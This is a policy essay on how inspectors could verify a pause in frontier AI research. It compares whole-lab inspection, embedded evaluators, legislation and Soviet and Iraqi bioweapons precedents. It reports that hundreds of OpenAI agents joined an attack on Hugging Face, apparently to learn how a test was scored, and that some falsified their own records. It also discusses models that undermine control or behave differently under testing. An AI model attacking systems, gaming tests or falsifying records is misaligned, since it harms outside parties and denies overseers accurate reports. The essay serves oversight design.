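| Whole-lab inspection, from AI Frontiers | The American and Chinese governments | Buildings, staff, messages, work logs, code and computing records | Unclear, since their access is read-only | Their governments |
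| Scher's auditors | The authority that verifies the agreement | Enough to judge whether research is forbidden | Not specified | The same authority |
| Leicht's evaluators | Independent research organisations | Internal chat, logs and executives | Nothing | Government agencies |
| FRONTIER Act IVOs | Licensed private bodies that the company hires | Unredacted records, systems and staff, on request | Nothing, but they recommend corrections | The Commerce Department and the company |

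### Whole-lab inspection

Whole-lab inspection would use people rather than chip-monitoring technology to check that a pause is being kept. People who think a pause with China is unworkable often say it would need chip monitoring that a hostile state couldn't fool, which nobody has yet perfected. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, suggested the inspection idea, and AI Frontiers published it as a guest commentary on 5 August 2026, eight days after the AI employees' statement.

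Inspectors would work alongside employees in the offices and data centres, where they could examine the hardware. They would also have read-only accounts on the company's systems, which would let them see its messages, work logs, code and computing records. A company's chief information security officer has similar access. Governments wouldn't need to build much, because AI companies already keep logs of their experiments and of the jobs that staff submit to the chips.

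That is far more than anyone could read, so AI tools would search it first. The inspectors could direct the company's own agents, or an outside model they trust, to look for possible violations, and then examine those themselves. They could question employees about their work. They would also identify the computing jobs that use the most chips and check whether those jobs are capabilities research.

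Suppose one week's list includes a large training run labelled as a safety project. An inspector could read the code, check the training data, read what the team wrote about the run beforehand, and ask an engineer why it needs so many chips. If the team's messages are all about raising the model's programming scores, the label is probably wrong.

It makes sense for inspectors to start with the largest computing jobs because developers eventually have to test promising ideas at scale. But this would miss much of the early work, which often needs only a few chips.

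According to AI Frontiers, spotting forbidden training runs and research "may be largely trivial" with this much access. Hiding an unapproved training run would be as hard as getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison fits a giant training run better than a small experiment, which an inspector might see without recognising.

Some of the rules AI Frontiers suggests would make inspection easier by giving inspectors something to measure. A government could limit how long agents may work unsupervised, and an inspector can check a limit of, say, eight hours without understanding the research. It could also limit how much computing power a company uses to run models for its own purposes. It could compare a model's abilities before and after post-training, and allow post-training only for approved purposes such as medicine.

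The proposal is less clear about who would give the orders. Its inspectors are supposed to stop AI systems from starting training runs, but their read-only access wouldn't let them do that. Presumably they would report to their governments, and a regulator would issue the order.

A bigger weakness is that the inspectors would depend on the company's own records. A single dishonest team might be unable to alter the logs, but a company's leaders could keep secret research off the monitored systems, much as JPMorgan left its portfolio data out of its reports to the OCC. If the inspectors searched with the company's own AI agents, the leaders could also find out what the inspectors were looking for. Inspectors would therefore need their own copies of the logs, their own AI models, and an independent measurement to compare with the logs, such as the data centre's electricity use.

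### Could foreign inspectors steal the technology?

Inspectors with read-only access can't alter code, but they can remember what they read, so one from a rival country could learn how to build the best AI models. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets leak anyway, because employees move between companies and post breakthroughs on internal chat, and a determined state can bribe insiders or hack the company.

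This is partly right, but someone allowed to read all of a company's secrets every day could leak more than a thief who steals some of them. A leak could also do more harm during a pause than before one, because a government could pass what it learned to a covert project. Scher includes keeping algorithms and data secret among his 28 methods because it would delay such projects at the start.

AI Frontiers points to the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to make one, but an AI inspector may have to read the training code to judge it, which would reveal the company's secrets.

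Governments could reduce the exposure by having inspectors read the most sensitive code only on the company's premises, without taking copies. Each country's own inspectors could do the detailed reading while foreign colleagues checked a sample. Scher suggests software that would report only that a piece of code breaks the rules, without revealing how the code works. But each measure would also give foreign inspectors less evidence, which a government that deeply distrusts the other side may not accept.

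Security agencies might refuse to let inspectors in. In the comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that these agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology, and that inspectors would never see a classified site. The reply was that large numbers of chips are hard to hide, and that a country which refuses access gives others a reason to sabotage the site, as with nuclear enrichment plants. The threat of sabotage might deter some cheating, but it is dangerous between two countries with nuclear weapons, and it could lead to an attack on a site whose purpose nobody has established.

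### What Scher would add

At declared organisations, Scher would rely mainly on an AI system to screen all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and to call in a person only when something looked wrong. He sees two difficulties. Outsiders would have to confirm that the company ran the check every time, and they would have to trust that the AI reviewer was competent, hard to trick and not secretly sabotaging the check.

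Both designs have AI do the first reading. The main difference is that Scher's software would keep material away from people by default, while whole-lab inspectors could open anything. The software is better for privacy, but whole-lab access is better for following up a hunch, such as one about a team that has suddenly stopped writing about its work.

Scher also lists several measures that depend more on people, such as interviewing researchers about what they have done since the restrictions began. An official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview a site's staff. At an AI company, inspectors could ask five members of a team separately what last month's experiment was for and see whether their answers agree.

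Companies might also have to register their research plans before starting work. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also let an inspector report an unregistered project without first settling whether the research is forbidden. Registration is less useful against a team that files a vague plan, and even an honest team may not be able to predict where its research will lead.

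Companies would also have to keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over any that inspectors ask for. Companies would probably find this easier to accept than a resident inspector, but Scher considers such records weaker evidence. He suggests a cryptographically signed record of the company's code, which would make later tampering easier to detect. Inspectors could also compare the records with what the company releases. If its new model is much better than the last and no recorded project explains why, they should investigate.

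The easiest of these measures to carry out is a signed statement. At least five employees from different divisions would periodically have to declare that no forbidden research was under way or planned. Scher's model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which American chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and can be prosecuted for certifying false ones. He doesn't expect signatures to stop a highly competent cheat, but they might make cheating harder, because the leaders would have to find five people who were willing to lie or who knew nothing about the project. Inspectors would also have reason to interview anyone who refused to sign.

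### Watching the staff

All this involves a lot of surveillance. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and, for the most sensitive work, secure rooms where phones aren't allowed. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. But employees who accept that from their employer may reasonably object when two governments can read the same material.

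Surveillance could also make detection harder. If employees know that an inspector may read their messages, those with something to hide will talk somewhere else. And if an employee contacts an inspector on a work computer, the company's monitoring may record the contact. Inspectors at an AI company would need a private office, as resident inspectors at nuclear plants have, and a way for staff to reach them outside the company's network.

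### Officials or independent researchers?

Leicht wants "a few people" from an independent organisation inside each leading AI company at all times. They would read the internal chat, sit in the cafeteria, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. He wants them to watch the company as a whole, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, long before there is a product to test. The same organisations would also investigate after something went wrong.

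These evaluators could not order the company to do anything, but they could directly contact an official who could intervene. They might do so if the company seemed about to let its AI systems take over the design of their successors, which is close to what an inspector would look for during a pause.

Leicht first argues that the US government lacks the experts, while organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, already have them. He adds that several parts of the government are competing to run AI policy, and an independent organisation could work for whichever wins. He also expects AI researchers to be more open with people they know, and predicts that a chat channel would go quiet if officials joined it. Finally, he thinks embedding is too intrusive for the government to do directly, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing political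 officials in companies.

The point about expertise is persuasive for now, though there are few such experts outside government either. By Leicht's own account, METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, and one organisation isn't enough. His point about familiarity also counts against him, because evaluators who get on well with the staff may be slow to suspect them. He accepts that capture is a risk, and proposes rotating the evaluators and bringing in more organisations. He also expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires companies to admit them. This is plausible, since an evaluator who needs an invitation has a reason not to offend the company.

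Keeping officials out of the building would reduce the danger of political misuse but not remove it. Anyone who can read a company's messages can also learn which employees criticise the president or talk to journalists. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Leicht would begin without a new law, relying on phone calls from the White House and on companies being too cautious to refuse. He admits that people who distrust the administration will be less comfortable with this. A law would offer more protection, especially if it limited inspectors to questions about the pause and required them to log every search for a court to review.

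### The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would put something similar into law. Under the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO would continuously assess whether a very large developer is controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company. The company would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require IVO staff to work on site.

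Companies could impose only narrow confidentiality rules on the IVO, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. A pause would need a similar rule so that the government would learn what a company had refused to show.

The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could then suspend the work.

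These rules would need changes before an IVO could enforce a pause. A forbidden experiment on a small model would rarely pose an imminent catastrophic risk, so the 72-hour rule would usually not apply, and the IVO might not mention the experiment until its next regular report. Telling the company at the same time as the government makes sense when both want to fix a safety problem, but it gives a company that is hiding something time to destroy the evidence.

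The company would also choose its own IVO. The government could license only organisations that had shown they were independent of the AI industry, but an IVO would still want to keep its client. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the regulator should assign and pay the inspectors instead. The bill does give an IVO one reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

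In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Current voluntary commitments are weaker than the bill. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

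### How many inspectors would a company need?

A company with 3,000 technical staff, working in teams of six with one project each, would have 500 projects to follow. Each inspector might have 25 hours a week for reviewing projects, after meetings, training and writing reports. Following one project closely might take five hours a week, enough to read the team's messages, look at its main experiments and code changes, and talk to someone on the team. These figures are guesses, but the number of inspectors needed would depend on each of them.

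Following every project closely would take 2,500 hours a week, or 100 inspectors. Adding 40% for managers, computing specialists and cover for absences brings the total to 140, about one for every 21 technical staff.

Sorting the projects by risk would greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed. Say 100 of them involve training methods or research agents and get the full five hours. Another 150 could drift into forbidden work and get one hour each, and the remaining 250, on products and maintenance, get an average of 12 minutes. The total is 700 hours a week, which takes 28 inspectors, or about 39 with the extra staff. If Leicht's "few people" means four, they would have 100 hours a week, enough to follow 20 projects closely or spend 12 minutes on each of the 500.

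Thirty-nine inspectors is roughly one for every 77 technical staff. JPMorgan had about one examiner for every 2,400 employees in 2012, although most of those employees did nothing that needed close examination. Five AI companies of this size would need about 195 inspectors, more than the 150 or so resident inspectors the NRC had in late 2022, and most of them would have to understand advanced AI research. A pause would leave some capabilities researchers without their usual work, and the government could recruit them, though they should not inspect their former colleagues.

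If AI tools halved the review time, the company would need about 20 inspectors instead of 39. But false alarms would add some of that work back. Suppose the staff and their AI agents make 10,000 code changes a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. At half an hour each, those 100 false alarms would take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten inspectors. Agents also let each team run more experiments, which would give inspectors more to review. Inspectors would need regular retraining too. Krywko reported in September that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

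Another problem with sorting by risk is that it depends on how each team describes its work. A covert project that its team labels as product maintenance would get 12 minutes of inspection a week. JPMorgan's traders escaped attention in much the same way. Random checks would help, and inspectors would need only two more people to give ten randomly chosen projects from the 250 low-risk ones a full five-hour review each week. A mislabelled project that lasted six months would then have about a 65% chance of at least one full review, though the inspector would still have to recognise what it was.

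## What access do outsiders have inside AI companies today?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their offices. These embedded evaluators come from organisations such as METR, enter with the company's consent, and mostly study whether its AI models and safety practices are sound. In September the chief executives of both companies promised evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has announced that METR now gets it, while OpenAI has granted much less. No evaluator is there to look for forbidden research, but their visits are the best evidence so far of how inspection inside an AI company might go.

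Outsiders used to test models mainly from a distance, usually shortly before release, by setting the model tasks through a connection the company provided. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first embedded assessment took place in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

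### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented visit followed the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined in July, apparently to learn how a test they were taking was scored. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. That evening Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went into the company. Four weeks later they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also describes their working conditions in unusual detail.

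OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigation excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated the attack, and what it planned to fix. It also excluded related incidents before and after the chosen dates, even though OpenAI had described some of them in public.

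These limits may be acceptable in a voluntary investigation of one incident, but they would make a pause inspection ineffective, because a company that chooses the dates it covers can leave out the weeks when it broke the rules.

Within those limits, the investigators had good access, and it improved. They had planned to stay for two days and started with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. By the last visit they had 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, or about 1,300 across both sets. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

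METR reports that both return visits led it to expand and revise its account significantly. Until the third visit, its investigators thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name. If the team had stopped after two days, it would have published a less detailed and partly wrong account, based on records that the company had picked.

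METR also checked whether the records were complete. It took 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From the results, it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A pause inspector could do the same with computing jobs, by drawing 100 at random from a data centre's records and asking for the plan, code and results of each. But the check is reliable only if the list being sampled is reliable, and METR's list came from OpenAI. An inspector would want a list that neither the company nor its agents could edit.

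The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from the company. They also couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, and wants outside experts who investigate the worst ones to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

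### Who read the transcripts

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, as many were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They also made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR expects that others remain. The investigators checked what they could by hand but admit that they often had to defer to the agents.

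OpenAI supplied the computing for free, and METR values it at roughly $400,000, or about $22,000 per investigator per day. At that rate, 39 inspectors working 250 days a year would use more than $200 million of computing. Routine inspection would presumably involve less reading than an investigation of this kind, and prices may fall. But a government that budgeted only for salaries would be badly short of money, and its inspectors might then have to ask the company for computing.

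### What METR could publish

OpenAI let the investigators describe the terms of their visit in general terms, and it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the published report, so they paraphrased some of the rest. In return, they could open the published report with a statement about whether the redactions mattered. They wrote there that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

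OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

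This admission deserves credit, because few investigators are so frank about such pressure. It also shows how capture can begin without laziness or bribes. An official with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back, but examiners at the New York Fed had that right and still deferred to the banks.

### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and asked governments to require the same access at other leading AI companies.

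Altman promised the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be a poor rule for evidence of a covert project.

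Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who never reads an internal message.

Some critics objected to the companies setting the terms at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, self-policing is still a problem because a company can drop a voluntary promise when competition gets harder.

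### What Anthropic has done since

On 18 September, Anthropic announced Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the testing of models and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

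*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged at the time that pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is a good reason to agree, since nobody has shown that AI evaluators are less sensitive to who pays them than those auditors were.

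The METR arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

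In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment prompted calls for regulation and worries about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement. A pause inspector would have to make a similar assessment, so it is encouraging that an outside organisation could make one and publish it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

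### What OpenAI granted in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has a different assignment.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice if they did (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. There is only a preliminary agreement for METR to also assess OpenAI's monitoring.

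Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and will do so at OpenAI mainly to help the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he welcomes the programme as a whole and considers the four organisations good choices.

Transluce has the shortest visit, with six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

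| | Promised in September | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Announced in October, as part of the ongoing commitment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Systems | Like an employee's | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
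| Staff | Like an employee's | Like an employee's | Pre-approved employees, and others once OpenAI knows | No interviews in the announced terms |
| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Who can end it | The company, since the promise is voluntary | Presumably Anthropic | Presumably OpenAI | No rule in the announced terms |

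No law requires either company to keep its evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as Charnock and colleagues note, but an annual audit does not give outsiders a permanent presence inside the company.

### Should evaluators see more?

The main argument for embedding is that a finished model reveals too little about how a company made it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem began much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before it releases anything. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending questions to a model. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

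This argument is sound, although Apollo had an interest in its conclusion because it was already trying to become an embedded evaluator. The argument applies even more strongly to a pause. A company might do forbidden research for six months without producing a new model, and an inspector who saw only released products would then find nothing.

The companies have reasons for limiting access. Anthropic argues that malicious people could use some of the information, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators on site may come across secrets by accident, that companies fear legal trouble if an assessment uncovers wrongdoing, and that staff have to spend time answering questions. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads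 OpenAI's assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covers some of its researchers' most sensitive tools.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss the company only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge, which OpenAI left out of its announcement.

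On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to control what evaluators publish or take with them, but a much weaker reason to control which employees they may talk to. Anthropic has trade secrets too, so if METR's access there is as broad as Anthropic describes, OpenAI could offer something similar. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference in access either, because Anthropic had none to follow.

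OpenAI's restrictions on conversations with employees matter most for detecting secret work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI says evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and Apollo may disclose when the company has refused to confirm something. These rules would protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but would also let it learn which employees had talked to the evaluators.

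### Why an evaluator is not yet a pause inspector

Suppose a research pause began while Apollo's team was still at OpenAI, and an engineer who was not on the approved list told one of the evaluators over lunch that a large "safety" run was meant to make the next model better at programming. The evaluator would have to bring in OpenAI before pursuing the conversation. Apollo could ask to see the run, but it would have no legal right to, and the request would have little to do with the questions it came to answer. Even if Apollo became convinced the engineer was right, it could not order anyone to stop.

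A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has the right to hear the same complaint in private, look at the equipment, and call the regulator, whether or not the plant's owner likes the result. An evaluator at OpenAI depends on the company's consent. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access they request. But Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers could treat a refusal as a warning, as at Votkinsk.

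Today's evaluators also have a different purpose from inspectors during a pause. They mostly check whether a company's models behave well and whether its safeguards work. A company could pass both checks while breaking a pause, since a forbidden research project might produce a well-behaved model. Amodei does want evaluators to verify promises to slow down, but by "pacing" he means leaving enough time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

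Even a thorough evaluator can also be looking in the wrong place. METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers one large training run that the company has openly identified, but a team hiding its work would keep it out of any such run. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest, among other safeguards, keeping evaluators physically apart from operations unrelated to their assessment. That would suit a safety review, but a pause inspector would need to be able to enter those operations, because a team hiding a project would present it as one of them.

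If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about its access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. It is independent of the company's managers, but it is not a government body and could not enforce a pause. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious problems to a government body when other routes have failed, and suggest that evaluators could one day check compliance with promises to slow down.

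A law could supply much of what is missing. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Checking compliance with those limits would be nearly the same job as inspecting a pause, and inspectors would have the same need to open any project and talk to staff in private. A government could build on the teams already in place, which know the companies' systems and have learned how long it takes to make sense of them. It would probably have to choose and pay the teams itself, and give them an official to call who could stop the work. The teams would still need the expertise to recognise a forbidden experiment.

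## Have inspectors recognised forbidden research in biology?

Biology is the closest precedent for inspecting AI research, because a laboratory can use the same tanks, microbes and skills to make a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors recognised forbidden biological work in the Soviet Union and Iraq, but they relied on more than what they saw on site. In the Soviet Union, they knew what to look for because a senior scientist had defected. In Iraq, they identified the weapons work largely from import records, three years after a UN team had visited the main weapons plant and mistaken it for an animal-feed factory.

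To catch this kind of cheating, inspectors must notice something odd, recognise what it is, and prove it to people who would rather not believe it. For example, a sealed grinding machine would be out of place in a medical laboratory, and an inspector who knows how weapons makers turn dried bacteria into a breathable powder may recognise its purpose. But if the director insists that it grinds salt, as officials at one Soviet institute did, the inspector still needs a sample, a document or a witness to prove otherwise.

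### The Soviet programme's civilian front

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but continued its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did research, development and production for the programme.

Western governments noticed signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had many other worrying signs. But their leaders confronted Moscow only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a huge research system developing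 genetically engineered germs. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), officials treated his story with caution at first because the West knew little about him.

Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal documents showing that Soviet leaders decided to keep lying about their biological weapons programme. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed a little more openness, then retreated when the defence minister objected. After the American and British ambassadors protested that May, a member of the Politburo sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world and to each other, including their own president. An inspector who questions senior people may therefore hear a false denial from someone who believes it.

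### What the visitors saw in 1991

In January 1991 a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in these visits and later ones, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides had negotiated for so long over where the team could go and what it could record that the Soviets had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

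The visitors still noticed much that was suspicious. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the grinding machines for salt.

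Pasechnik's information let the team recognise what it was seeing, and Hoffman reports that its members left even more suspicious than when they arrived. But they could not prove their suspicions. They had little time, could not examine documents, and argued with their hosts about taking samples. Kelly concedes that the visits never produced a "smoking gun".

A Soviet team visited four American sites that December and saw the remains of a weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969, including derelict bunkers and filling lines. The Soviets claimed that America was keeping its old equipment in reserve. Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match the charges against Moscow, and he is probably right. But nobody could disprove the claim from an old fermentation tank alone, and both sides interpreted such equipment partly by what they already believed.

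The proof came from people rather than from the visits. In April 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, issued a decree confirming that the programme had been offensive, as The Spectator (1993) reported. That year Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who later called himself Ken Alibek, reached the United States. He knew more about the organisation than Pasechnik. He had also been on the Soviet side during the visits, and he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. Kelly still credits the visits with confirming Pasechnik's account and encouraging Yeltsin to admit the truth.

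Neither the defectors nor the visitors exposed everything. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. An agreement in September 1992 gave the Americans and British short-notice access to non-military sites. They visited four in 1993 and 1994 and found signs of weapons work after 1975 at three of them. But Russia drew the legal boundaries of some sites so that neighbouring buildings were off limits, and it never let the visitors into its military laboratories. A decade later, Western experts still disagreed about whether the programme was running, dormant or finished.

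Companies objected too. When the Russians asked to visit two Pfizer sites in 1994, the company was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly thinks the visits probably didn't harm Pfizer's business, but the drug industry's anger contributed to America's decision in 2001 to reject a protocol for verifying the convention. Governments designing inspections of AI companies should expect similar resistance, and would do better to settle the rules on trade secrets before the first visit.

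### The animal-feed plant in the Iraqi desert

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had none. The next month it listed Al Hakam, an isolated complex about 60 kilometres southwest of Baghdad, as a civilian plant that would make vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. Iraq later said that Al Hakam had produced about 8,400 litres of anthrax and 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in 1990.

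An UNSCOM team toured ten Iraqi sites in September and early October 1991 and took Al Hakam for an unfinished feed plant. The team's summary, quoted in CBW Events' *October 2016 selections* (2016), reasoned that Iraq's weapons research must have been leading to a production plant, and added that the site "may not have yet been identified". The inspectors still recommended that UNSCOM keep monitoring Al Hakam, which proved very useful.

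Iraq had made the plant hard to recognise by destroying its germs, weapons and many of its records, and then turning Al Hakam into a working business. The *Compendium*, a history of the programme by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, records that the plant made nearly ten tonnes of feed from brewery waste in 1993, and 40 to 50 tonnes of insecticide a year. Some batches of the insecticide killed less than a quarter of the insects in laboratory tests, and farmers complained that the powder was so fine that it drifted off in a cloud. UNSCOM measured the particles at 1 to 10 microns, a good size for spreading germs through the air. That was odd, but a badly run factory short of spare parts might also make a bad insecticide.

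Experts with access to Iraq's Al Hakam plant disagreed about it for years. A 1994 inspection report concluded that Iraq could not use the plant to produce biological weapons. This conclusion infuriated some of the inspectors on the team and UNSCOM's own analysts, according to a former official whose account CBW Events cites.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of food for bacteria

UNSCOM made more progress by trying to account for what Iraq had bought. In autumn 1994 it used its own inspections and information from other governments to draw up a balance sheet of equipment and growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* collects the relevant passages from UN reports.

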